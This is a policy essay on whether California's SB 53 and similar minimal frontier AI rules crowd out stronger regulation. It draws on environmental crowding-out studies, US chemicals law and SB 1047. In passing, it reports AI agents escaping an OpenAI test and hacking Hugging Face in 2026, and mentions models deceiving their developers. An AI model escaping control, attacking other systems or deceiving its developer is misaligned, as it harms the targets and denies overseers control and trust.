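# Whether a minimal set of AI rules that fits any architecture crowds out stronger frontier AI regulation

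## What a policy core is and how it could crowd out stronger rules

Frontier AI regulation governs companies that build the most capable AI systems. It mainly addresses catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. In the United States, states have written most of this law so far, starting with California. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator that relies on disclosure and incident reporting. People still disagree about whether SB 53 will lead to stronger rules.

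The disagreement sharpened in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps without supervision) escaped from a test at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August a state official told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Wiener and Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that California would have been better prepared under SB 1047. Newsom's spokesperson replied that the governor had signed SB 53 and that it "was designed to be updated". In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Office of the Governor of California, 2026) recommended mandatory standards, independent testing and a state power to order emergency shutdowns. Anyone who saw SB 53 as a first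 step can cite these recommendations, but a sceptic can answer that they are not law and that they followed a series of break-ins that SB 53 did not bring to light.

### The tools in the policy core

A policy core is the small set of rules that people with different views of AI risk can all accept. An early version came from Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. They still disagreed about SB 1047 after its veto, but in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) they agreed that companies should disclose more and that employees who raise alarms need protection. They called transparency "lower-downside" than other regulation and more likely to win wide support. The core discussed here is mainly disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and liability.

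Disclosure rules require a company to publish what it plans or has found. SB 53's main disclosure duty applies to large frontier developers, which are companies that develop frontier models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Each large developer must publish a safety framework ("frontier AI framework" in the statute), which is its written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. As Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, the company chooses the methods in its plan, but the law then requires it to follow them. A company can therefore comply with a weak plan as long as it follows it. Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate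 As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could write that it does essentially nothing about these risks and still comply.

Incident reporting gives the government facts that a company might prefer to withhold. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The usefulness of such a duty depends almost entirely on which incidents trigger it. SB 53 mostly covers incidents that have already caused death, injury or catastrophic harm, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The Hugging Face case showed that a large hack with no casualties can fall outside that list.

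Whistleblower protection forbids companies from punishing employees who report danger or lawbreaking. The other tools depend on it, because a regulator who reads only company documents has few ways of learning that a company has abandoned its plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation expected enforcement of SB 53 to rely on press reports, tips from insiders and the attorney general's suspicions. Yet SB 53 protects only employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed protection for contractors late in the process, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized the late amendments for narrowing eligibility.

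Under liability, someone sues after harm occurs and a court can make the developer pay, which gives developers a reason to take care without a regulator prescribing how. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* contrasts this with SB 53, which applies mainly before harm occurs and puts little emphasis on liability. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, tried liability in November 2026, when he sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents.

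Liability fits awkwardly in the core because people may agree only on the general law that courts already apply. Critics attacked SB 1047 partly because it would have created new liability. Some proposals would therefore offer a safe harbor, which reduces legal liability for those who meet a stated standard.

### What a stronger rule adds

Under every rule in the core, the company still decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Stronger rules move part of that decision outside the company. Mandatory testing requires a developer to check a model for specified dangers, even if its own plan doesn't include those checks. In an audit, an independent party examines whether the company has kept its promises or met a standard. Other rules let an official block a model's release or withdraw the model. Licensing goes furthest, because the developer needs government approval before it can proceed.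 An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, used the example of aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration approves a new airplane before it flies.

Support for rules of this kind no longer comes only from critics of the industry. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for mandatory testing and audits of frontier models and for a power to block or reverse their release. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted him in *SB 813* (2026), its analysis of a bill on AI auditing. The committee also noted that California had not yet enacted an independent audit requirement. Newsom has since signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies licensed by government that assess how developers handle risk. The November recommendations would then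 make independent testing compulsory.

How much the stronger rules add is disputed. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles and found only partial or vague alignment, because the law yields "disclosure of intentions" where the principles require verified compliance. SB 1047 would have scored higher on several of them. These scores depend partly on the choice of principles, since any disclosure law will rank low against principles that emphasize verification. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* starts from the opposite preference and counts the law's narrowness as its merit.

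### Architecture-agnostic rules

A rule is architecture-agnostic if it would still apply and make sense for AI systems built quite differently from today's language models. A duty to report serious harm is one example, because a death caused by an AI system would be reportable whether the system was a language model or something not yet invented.

A threshold in training operations does not qualify, because it relies on an observed link between the computing power used to train a model and what the model can do, and that link can weaken. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below SB 53's threshold in 2025, although US government testing found them far more vulnerable to hijacking than comparable American models. More efficient training methods could put still more capable models below the threshold. SB 53 partly addresses this by counting operations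 from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, the Department of Technology must also recommend changes to the definitions every year.

SB 53 therefore mixes the two sorts of rule. Its duty to report harm is agnostic, but the duty falls only on developers who cross the compute threshold. Other ways of choosing whom to regulate have costs of their own:

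- Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, proposed that statutes cover large developers and not particular models. A revenue test of this kind survives a change in technology, but it could miss a small company with a dangerous system.
- *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) tied the definition of a frontier model to dangerous capabilities. That comes closest to the actual worry, but someone has to assess a model before anyone knows whether the law covers it.

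Even disclosure depends somewhat on how the industry builds its systems. If progress stops coming mainly from very large initial training runs, many smaller companies in different countries might reach the frontier. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that regulators would then struggle to cover them all.

An agnostic rule can be strong. One example would be a power to withdraw any AI system that gives expert help with biological weapons. The policy core tends to be agnostic because people who disagree about where AI is heading find it easier to accept rules that do not depend on who is right.

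### Floors, ceilings and preemption

Preemption occurs when a higher government's law displaces a lower government's law. SB 53 does this on a small scale, preempting regulation of frontier models by Californian cities and counties. The larger question is whether Congress will preempt the states.

A federal rule can act as a floor, which sets a minimum but lets states demand more, so it preempts only weaker state laws. A ceiling also sets the most that anyone can demand. In November 2026, Newsom urged Congress and the president to adopt California's framework or treat it as a floor, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

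A law can also act as a ceiling in practice without legally barring stricter rules. SB 53 does not prevent California's legislature from passing a stricter law next year, but it will have acted as a ceiling if the legislature never does so because passing SB 53 used up the political will.

### How a mild rule could crowd out a strong one

Crowding out occurs when adopting a mild rule lowers the chance that a stronger one follows. It can happen through law, politics or institutions.

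A mild law can legally crowd out stronger ones through preemption. One state passes it, other states copy it, and Congress can then enact the tested text and forbid states to go further. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to SB 53 as a federal standard for this reason. California passes hundreds of bills a year and can fix its own mistakes, but Congress may need years to amend a statute even when most members agree. It could therefore "lock in" a standard that becomes outdated as the technology changes. State laws may also provoke preemption. According to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, the spread of laws modelled on SB 53 left congressional Republicans and the AI lobby determined to override them.

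Crowding out through politics requires no change in the law. Once a governor has signed a bill, legislators and journalists turn to other subjects, and opponents of further rules can say that the matter is settled. When Mission Local asked about the missing provisions of SB 1047, Newsom's office responded by pointing to his signature on SB 53. The reply shows how easily an official can use a mild law to deflect a demand for a stronger one, but it is weak evidence of lasting crowding out, because Newsom recommended much stronger rules about two months later.

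Institutional crowding out is slower. Companies write their procedures around the mild rule and agencies build their forms and teams around it, which gives both a reason to resist rebuilding them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* predicted that companies would not keep different safety practices in different states, so SB 53 would in effect set a national standard. A Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), *Trust but Verify*, expects California's early choices, such as how much detail a safety framework must contain, to shape how the state manages risk "for years to come". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want SB 53 to succeed and call it a first step, but their point about early choices would apply equally to bad ones.

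### How a mild rule could lead to a strong one

A ratchet is the opposite case, in which the mild rule makes a stronger one more likely. The usual argument for it is that disclosure gives lawmakers evidence for their next decision. This is supposed to ease what Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which lawmakers may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. In *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, Anthropic presented transparency as a way for policymakers to learn whether further regulation is warranted. Kolt and Brass, in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, similarly expected reporting to help policymakers design better-targeted rules.

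The argument works only if the mild rule produces the information. In the Hugging Face case, the public learned the details from OpenAI and from investigators OpenAI had let in on its own terms. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The Office of Emergency Services' first yearly summary of incidents is not due until January 2027, so it is too early to say that this channel has failed. Legislators did learn from the incident itself that the reporting threshold was too high to catch it.

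A ratchet can also work by building expertise. An agency that receives reports needs staff who can understand them, and those staff can later write or enforce a stricter rule. Similarly, SB 813 is meant to organize private auditors, and a legislature will find it easier to mandate audits once competent auditors exist.

Finally, the mild rule can make the next step easier. Once companies have published safety frameworks, auditors have something to audit. Once a reporting office exists, legislators can cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, as Newsom's advisers recommend, by changing a number. The first law also changes the debate in other states. Singer and Phillips-Robins expected supporters of New York's pending bill to say that their state should at least match California. But states that copy a mild law get only mild rules, and the copying could spread what is in practice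 a ceiling on regulation.

A mild law followed by a strong one is not proof of a ratchet. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and now wants SB 53 strengthened. Anthropic moved from supporting transparency rules in July 2025 to supporting binding tests in June 2026. Both shifts came after SB 53 or the campaign for it, but they also came as AI systems grew more capable and, in OpenAI's case, after its own agents had attacked another company. Those events might have led to the same demands even if California had passed nothing. Identifying a ratchet requires comparing the chance of a strong rule after a mild one passed with the chance if it had failed, and we can observe only one of those cases.

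### When accepting the mild rule is the better choice

In a simple model, a strong rule is worth S to someone who wants it, and a mild rule is worth a smaller amount, M. If that person holds out for the strong rule, it passes with probability p0, and if it fails there is no rule, which is worth nothing. Holding out is therefore worth p0 × S on average.

If the person accepts the mild rule, the strong one replaces it later with probability p1. Accepting is worth M for certain, plus a chance p1 of gaining the difference between the two rules. It is therefore the better choice when

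M + p1(S − M) > p0 × S.

Crowding out means p1 is smaller than p0, and a ratchet means p1 is larger. With S = 10 and M = 3, the condition becomes 3 + 7 × p1 > 10 × p0.

| Chance of the strong rule if one holds out (p0) | Accepting is better if p1 is above | Largest drop from p0 to p1 before accepting becomes worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | about 0.29 | about 0.21 |
| 0.8 | about 0.71 | about 0.09 |

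At p0 = 0.3, accepting the mild rule is never worse than holding out. If the mild rule destroys every chance of the strong one, the two choices are equal. At p0 = 0.8, a fairly small amount of crowding out makes accepting a mistake. If there is no crowding out, accepting is always better. Anyone arguing for holding out therefore has to show that crowding out exists and is large enough to outweigh the certain benefit of the mild rule.

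People who agree on both probabilities can still choose differently because they value the rules differently. Someone who thinks that disclosure without verification achieves little might set M at 1. At p0 = 0.5, that person should accept the mild rule only if p1 exceeds about 0.44, compared with about 0.29 when M = 3. Someone who thinks the strong rule would do less good than the mild one should accept the mild rule and hope that it crowds out the strong one. A coalition for the policy core can therefore include members who want opposite things from it. This may help the core pass, but it may also make the coalition's members unreliable predictors of what will follow.

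The model leaves out time. A mild rule starts to work when it takes effect, while people who hold out for a strong rule get nothing until it passes. But a strong rule is also worth less if it arrives late, even if it is certain to pass eventually. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by "about two years", though that is one person's rough guess.

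Delay is more serious when the harm is irreversible. In a passage that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in July 2025, the International AI Safety Report warned that waiting for stronger evidence could "even make mitigation impossible" if capabilities jump suddenly. This is as much a reason against holding out for a stronger rule, which leaves no rule in place in the meantime, as against accepting a mild rule that would not prevent the harm and would delay a rule that would.

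The model also assumes that the mild rule disappears if one holds out and loses. But in California, a mild rule passed a year after the veto of SB 1047 ended one attempt at a strong one. Let q be the chance that the mild rule is still available after such a defeat. Holding out is then worth p0 × S + (1 − p0) × q × M. If q is 1 and waiting does no harm, accepting is better only when p1 is greater than p0, so any crowding out would justify holding out. At p0 = 0.5, p1 would have to exceed 0.5, rather than about 0.29, for accepting to be better.

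## What earlier research found about mild rules displacing strong ones

Researchers studied whether mild measures displace strong ones well before California took up frontier AI. Most of them studied environmental policy, where governments often choose between a cheap measure with a small effect and a costly one with a much larger effect. Their experiments test the political channel of crowding out, in which a mild measure weakens demand for a strong one. The evidence for the legal and institutional channels is mostly theory and the history of particular statutes, especially the US law on toxic chemicals.

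### A mild policy next to a strong one

The experiments closest to a choice between two AI bills concern a carbon tax and a nudge, a policy that steers people toward an option without forbidding the others. In *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein recall that the economist Richard Thaler had noticed how little evidence there was that nudges displace stronger policies, and that the only reference he found was a newspaper article Loewenstein had co-written. The three researchers therefore ran six experiments, published in 2019. Their nudge would enrol households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out, and their tax was $40 per ton of carbon emissions.

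In the first experiment, 201 people imagined themselves as policymakers. Half could either pass the tax or do nothing, and 70% of them passed it. The other half could also pass the nudge, alone or with the tax, and only 55% of them passed the tax.

| What the researchers compared | People | Support for the strong policy without the nudge, or before it came up | Support with the nudge, or after it came up |
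|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax with and without the green nudge | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| The same, repeated | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| The same, with the tax's costs stressed | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| The same again, costs stressed | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Carbon tax with and without a pension nudge | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Carbon tax before or after the green nudge | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Higher social security tax before or after a pension nudge | 401 | 59% | 41% |
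| Carbon tax before or after the green nudge, policy-school alumni | 321 | 76% | 59% |

The size of the drop varied a good deal. In the second and third rows it was about 8 points, and neither result was statistically significant on its own at the 5% level. Pooling the environmental experiments gave an effect of 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.37). Support for the carbon tax fell when the nudge addressed the same problem but not when the nudge concerned pensions, so people were not simply reluctant to approve two policies at once. Hearing about the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

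Training in policy did little to help participants judge the two measures accurately. Like the other participants, alumni of Carnegie Mellon's public policy school rated the nudge at least as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. Of the full sample, 54% had held jobs that involved public policy.

In the last experiment, the researchers tried to correct that belief. Support for the tax was 70% among people who considered it first and 60% among those who considered the nudge first. When the researchers added that the nudge would do little and that most emissions came from other sources, support for the tax was 72%. It was 73% when they instead said that the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes. Support for the nudge stayed at around 80% with either message.

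This is encouraging for anyone who wants to pass a policy core first and a stronger rule later. They could say openly that the disclosure rule requires a company to publish a safety framework but not to have a good one, and this evidence suggests the rule would not lose support. But the correction worked on people who heard it while they were deciding. A stronger AI bill may come up years after the mild one, and a governor who signed the mild one has good reason to praise it.

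The experiments also asked for hypothetical choices and ended within minutes, so Hagmann and colleagues could measure how much support fell but not whether a fall of that size stops a bill. Support that falls from 72% to 63% is still a majority, and a legislature can easily ignore a policy even when 70% of voters want it. These percentages therefore can't be used as the fall from p0 to p1 in the decision rule set out earlier.

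### When companies act first

Research on voluntary restraint is also relevant because several AI developers had their own safety policies before any statute required them. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. They found that when companies adopted relatively modest voluntary programs to limit environmental harm, all three groups became less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

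Malhotra wrote in an article for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019) that companies may go beyond what the law requires to persuade citizens, activists and politicians that regulation is unnecessary. One of his examples was the stock market's circuit breakers, which halt trading during a crash and may have helped the industry avoid a tax.

Frontier AI is a favorable setting for this kind of crowding out because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and they can agree on a common promise more easily than thousands of manufacturers could. SB 53 falls between a promise and an ordinary rule because it makes a company's own plan binding. Voters may find a binding plan more reassuring than a voluntary one, which would make the effect larger, but the experiments covered only voluntary programs.

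In two studies reported in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler found that companies' announcements of a practice could increase, rather than reduce, support for laws requiring it, although the effect depended on people's politics. One explanation is that people take a company's decision to change its behavior as a sign that there is a problem worth regulating.

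The two findings may be compatible because they concern different kinds of laws. Malhotra and his co-authors compared modest programs with much more stringent regulation, whereas Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would make everyone do what some companies already did. A voluntary step could make it easier to require that step by law but harder to require more. SB 53 fits the first effect, since leading developers had published safety frameworks before California required them. Supporters and critics of the policy core disagree about whether the second effect holds for AI.

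### Household action and climate policy

A larger group of experiments concerns what people do at home. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan ran a campaign called *setsuden* to save electricity. Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions* describes a survey of 12,000 people there, conducted about four years later by the political scientist Seth Werfel. Half of them read about the campaign and ticked off the energy-saving steps they had taken during it. The others either read the description without the checklist or were told nothing about the campaign. People who had filled in the checklist were about 13% less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions. Werfel attributed this to their feeling that they had done enough.

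*Moderating spillover* (Sparkman, Attari and Weber, 2021) tested how general this result was. The first study analyzed responses from 3,182 people from the eastern and midwestern United States. Some participants ticked off common habits on a list, such as using low-energy light bulbs. Others ticked the same list and then wrote about how these habits related to their values. A control group did neither. Everyone then rated a carbon tax of $50 per ton. Half read that it would cost the average consumer about $60 a month, and half read that polluting industries would pay.

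Filling in the checklist lowered support for the tax by 0.16 standard deviations when individuals paid it. It had no detectable effect when industry paid, or when people had also written about their values. People who had only filled in the checklist were more likely to say that the individual tax was unfair because they were already doing a lot, and this statistically accounted for their lower support.

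A second study, with 1,599 people, used only the individual tax. This time the loss of support after the checklist was not statistically significant. Across both studies, the checklist lowered support by 0.12 standard deviations, well under half the effect Hagmann and his co-authors found for nudges. The researchers had also strengthened the writing task by asking about identity and society as well as values, and about motives other than saving money. With these changes, the task raised support. About 50% of the control group favored the tax, compared with 45% of those who only ticked the checklist and 57% of those who also did the writing task.

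Crowding out appeared again in New Zealand. Knook, Dorner and Stahlmann-Brown (2022), in *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support*, asked rural landowners about national policy after prompting some of them to think about cheap steps of their own. The 1,846 respondents owned "lifestyle blocks" (small rural properties), according to Landcare Research's *Crowding out*. The prompt reduced support for climate policy in agriculture, and it was more likely to reduce support for climate policy than for biodiversity policy.

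These studies test the political channel in settings that differ from AI regulation. A person who has changed light bulbs may feel entitled to refuse a carbon tax, but no voter has made a comparable sacrifice for AI safety. Rules on frontier AI also fall visibly on a few large companies, which resembles the version in which Sparkman and colleagues found no loss of support. The nudge experiments are a better guide, though they too compared a cheap policy with one that would raise participants' own bills. If voters give up the stronger rule mainly to avoid paying for it, the effect should be weaker for AI audits than for carbon taxes.

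Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, reviewed research of this kind and advised campaigners to present small actions as steps toward a larger goal. Supporters of a mild AI law can do the same, as long as they are willing to name the larger goal while the legislature is considering the bill. This may be difficult if the bill needs votes from people who do not share that goal.

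### Why firms restrain themselves

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model in which companies can limit their own pollution before the public decides whether to campaign for a law. The public would benefit from regulation but must pay to organize for it. If the companies cut pollution enough, the remaining gain from a law is no longer worth the cost of a campaign, so the public doesn't start one.

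As a made-up example, suppose a strict law is worth 10 to the public and the campaign for it costs 6. If the industry does nothing, the public campaigns and ends up with 4. If the companies offer voluntary limits worth slightly more than 4, the law would add less than 6, so the campaign is no longer worthwhile. The public is then slightly better off than if it had campaigned and won, and the companies avoid the law by offering limits worth less than half as much to the public. In the model, self-regulation can therefore leave everyone better off under some conditions, even though it prevents legislation.

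Their evidence came from releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. Companies cut these releases more where membership in conservation groups was higher, which the researchers used as a measure of the threat of regulation. This supports the claim that companies respond to the threat, but it does not establish that the cuts then prevented a law.

Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, added time and activist boycotts to a model of this sort. Self-regulation still saved administrative costs, but it also led to delays. With a regulator present, the firm regulated itself to prevent public regulation, while activists continued their boycotts to make public regulation more likely.

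Both models describe the political channel, and both need adjusting for frontier AI. A serious incident can lower the cost of a campaign by reducing the organizing it needs. The value of the strict law may also rise as systems become more capable. In the example above, if it rises from 10 to 15 while the voluntary limits are still worth 4, the law would add 11, and a campaign costing 6 would be worthwhile again. Crowding out would then be temporary unless the companies kept strengthening their voluntary limits. But the delay that Egorov and Harstad describe also does more harm when the technology moves quickly, because a law that arrives two years late may miss several generations of AI models.

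The welfare argument is also weaker for catastrophic risk, because it counts the savings on political campaigns as a benefit to society, and those savings are small compared with the possible harm. Dana and Nadler note that self-regulation may have smaller benefits than government regulation, and that its benefits depend on companies taking real action.

### Policies designed to tighten

The best-developed argument for starting small comes from climate policy. Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2018), in *Sequencing to ratchet up climate policy stringency*, argued that governments can choose early policies that make stricter ones possible later. They asked what prevents a strict policy from passing now and which milder policy would remove that obstacle. They grouped the obstacles into cost, the distribution of gains and losses, weak institutions, and the fear that other countries will free-ride.

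Germany was one of the two main cases. From 2000 it guaranteed generous prices for renewable electricity, which was expensive at the time. The guarantees helped build a market for solar panels, which became much cheaper, and created companies and owners with an interest in further climate policy. A later government could therefore ask for more renewable power at a lower price and with more allies.

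California was the other. In 2006 the state passed a law to return its emissions to their 1990 level by 2020, and in 2016 it added a target of 40% below that level for 2030. By then it had a staffed regulator and a working carbon market. In 2017 the legislature extended the market with a two-thirds majority, but the deal also placed a small restriction on stronger local rules by barring local air districts from setting their own carbon dioxide limits for the plants the market covered.

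These histories show that a strict policy can follow a mild one, and they offer plausible reasons for the connection. They cannot show how often this happens, because policy did tighten in both Germany and California. Both also had strong environmental movements, which might have won stricter rules without the mild ones.

For frontier AI, the framework is most useful as a test of what a disclosure law changes. Such a law can strengthen institutions, but it does much less about distribution. Renewable energy subsidies created an industry that wanted more climate policy, but a duty to publish a document creates few new beneficiaries. Private auditors of the kind SB 813 envisages could become a group that wants more regulation, although they would benefit from frequent audits, not necessarily strict ones. Disclosure also doesn't make safety testing cheaper, as subsidies did for solar panels,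 unless companies publish methods that others can use.

### Floors, ceilings and the correction of mistakes

Adopting rules in stages works only if someone keeps the power to take the next step. William Buzbee, a law professor, examined what happens to that power in *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007). He argued that regulatory floors and ceilings have very different effects on the institutions around them, even though the federal government sets the standard in both cases.

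If a federal floor is too lax, states can demand more, and courts can still award damages to people harmed by a company that complied with it. Congress can use what these state laws and lawsuits reveal about risks and remedies when it revises the standard. Under a ceiling, one federal decision shuts out the states and courts. Buzbee preferred to call a ceiling a "unitary federal choice", since it usually rules out weaker state laws as well as stronger ones. He expected such a standard to be more attractive to lobbyists, who need to win only once, and more likely to become outdated.

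This argument is about the legal channel. A ceiling can block a stronger rule even if public support for that rule keeps growing, and the opinion experiments could not detect this drawback.

Supporters of a single standard usually reply that it is cheaper to follow and prevents one state from imposing costs on the rest of the country. This argument is stronger for AI models than for factory emissions. A factory pollutes mainly its surroundings, so a state can reasonably set its own limits, but a developer typically trains one model and sells it everywhere. However, the few regulated companies can spread the cost of meeting several states' rules over very large revenues. Rapid change in AI also strengthens Buzbee's argument, because a locked-in standard goes out of date sooner.

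Some arrangements combine a federal standard with limited room for stricter state ones. Under the Clean Air Act, the federal government sets emission standards for new cars, California can apply for a waiver to set stricter ones, and other states may copy California's. Manufacturers face at most two standards, and California can still experiment. The weakness is that California needs federal permission.

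### The Toxic Substances Control Act, 1976 to 2016

US chemical law shows how these mechanisms can work together over decades. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 was strong on paper, because it let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict or ban chemicals that posed an "unreasonable risk". But it put the burden of proof on the agency. About 62,000 chemicals already on the market could stay there without a safety review. To order tests on one of them, the EPA usually had to show first that it might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it, often without the data those tests would have produced. To restrict a chemical, the agency had to choose the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection.

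The EPA's attempt to ban asbestos showed how demanding this was. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most products containing asbestos and issued the rule in 1989. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, holding that the agency had not adequately considered less burdensome alternatives. The EPA made little further use of its power to ban existing chemicals until Congress changed the law. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that since 1976 the EPA had restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals and had required tests on fewer than 200.

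States filled part of the gap. The act displaced state rules mainly where the EPA had regulated the same chemical, so states were largely free to act when the EPA did not. In 1986 California's voters passed Proposition 65, which requires warnings about chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. California passed a law against two groups of flame retardants in 2003, and Minnesota banned the plastic ingredient bisphenol A from baby bottles in 2009. In 2006 the European Union adopted a law requiring companies to supply safety data on the chemicals they sold.

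Senator Frank Lautenberg introduced a federal reform bill in 2005 and tried for years to pass one without success. The industry's position shifted in 2009, when its main trade association, the American Chemistry Council, endorsed modernizing the act. Its members faced a growing number of different state rules, and their customers no longer trusted federal oversight. In 2013, shortly before he died, Lautenberg, a Democrat, agreed on a compromise bill with Republican senator David Vitter. A later version passed the House by 403 votes to 12, and President Obama signed it in June 2016.

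The reform removed the "least burdensome" requirement and told the EPA to judge a chemical's risk without considering cost. It also set deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals and made it easier for the agency to order tests. In exchange, the industry got more preemption of state rules. Once the EPA defines the scope of its review of a high-priority chemical, states generally cannot impose new restrictions on the uses under review until the agency finishes. Its final decision can displace state restrictions on the same uses. Congress exempted Proposition 65 and state restrictions adopted before late April 2016. In March 2024, the EPA used the amended law to ban chrysotile asbestos, the only form that companies still imported.

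For most of its first thirty years, this history looks like institutional crowding out. The statute appeared to settle the matter, but it gave the EPA a procedure the agency could hardly use, and the 1991 judgment made that procedure even harder to use. If members of Congress thought the country already had a chemicals law, there was political crowding out too, but their motives are hard to separate from the industry's influence. A defender of the 1976 act can reply that the alternative might have been no federal law at all. The act also banned most uses of PCBs, a group of persistent industrial chemicals, so it was of some use from the start.

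From about 2003, the weak federal law looks more like a step toward stronger regulation, but the pressure for change came from outside it. State laws and European rules gave companies a reason to want a stronger EPA. States could apply that pressure because the federal law had not stopped them from setting stricter rules, and companies supported reform partly because it would limit what states could do next. If Congress had barred state rules in 1976, the industry would have had much less reason to bargain.

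A weak frontier AI law should be quicker to correct than a weak chemicals law, because a regulator faces a few large developers rather than tens of thousands of substances, and California can amend its own statute in a single session. But a weak AI law could do damage without lasting forty years, because the systems it covers can change completely in two or three.

The burden-of-proof problem applies most directly to AI. If officials had to prove that a model was dangerous before using the shutdown power that Newsom's advisers recommend, and only the developer had the evidence, they would be in much the same position as the EPA was with asbestos.

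## 2024: SB 1047 and the reasons for its veto

SB 1047, which Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to assess the risk of catastrophe themselves, let an outsider check their work, and hold back any model whose risk was unreasonable. Under the 1976 chemicals law, by contrast, the EPA usually had to show that a product was dangerous before it could act. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

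### What the bill would have required

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached the governor applied to "covered models", defined as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, where the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. The term also included covered models that had been fine-tuned (trained further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have revised the operation thresholds every year, but it could have changed the dollar thresholds only for inflation. Cheaper computing could therefore have exempted some models, because if the price of computing halved, a training run would need twice as many operations to cost $100 million.

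The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same act would be a crime when done by a person. The definition covered other harms of similar gravity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

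SB 1047 would have required the developer to write a safety and security protocol, the forerunner of SB 53's safety framework, before training began. The bill let the developer choose its own tests and safeguards but required them to satisfy a duty of reasonable care, so a plan to do nothing would have broken the law. It also required that an outsider be able to tell whether the developer had followed those tests and safeguards. The developer would have had to publish the protocol, leaving out trade secrets and details that could endanger public safety, and review it every year.

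The developer had to be able to promptly shut down the model's training and every copy under its control, and the protocol had to state when it would do so. No official could order a shutdown directly, but the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction. The shutdown requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) stressed to reassure people who work with open models.

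The bill's strongest provision barred a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer also couldn't use such a model itself, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. Before release, the developer had to test the model and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The developer made the first judgment about the risk without needing approval, so this was not licensing. But a court could later find that judgment careless, after considering how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols for similarly powerful models.

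From January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents and checked compliance with all the duties above, including the duty of care. The developer would have had to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The state's binding rules for these audits were not due until January 2027, so the first auditors would have followed general best practice.

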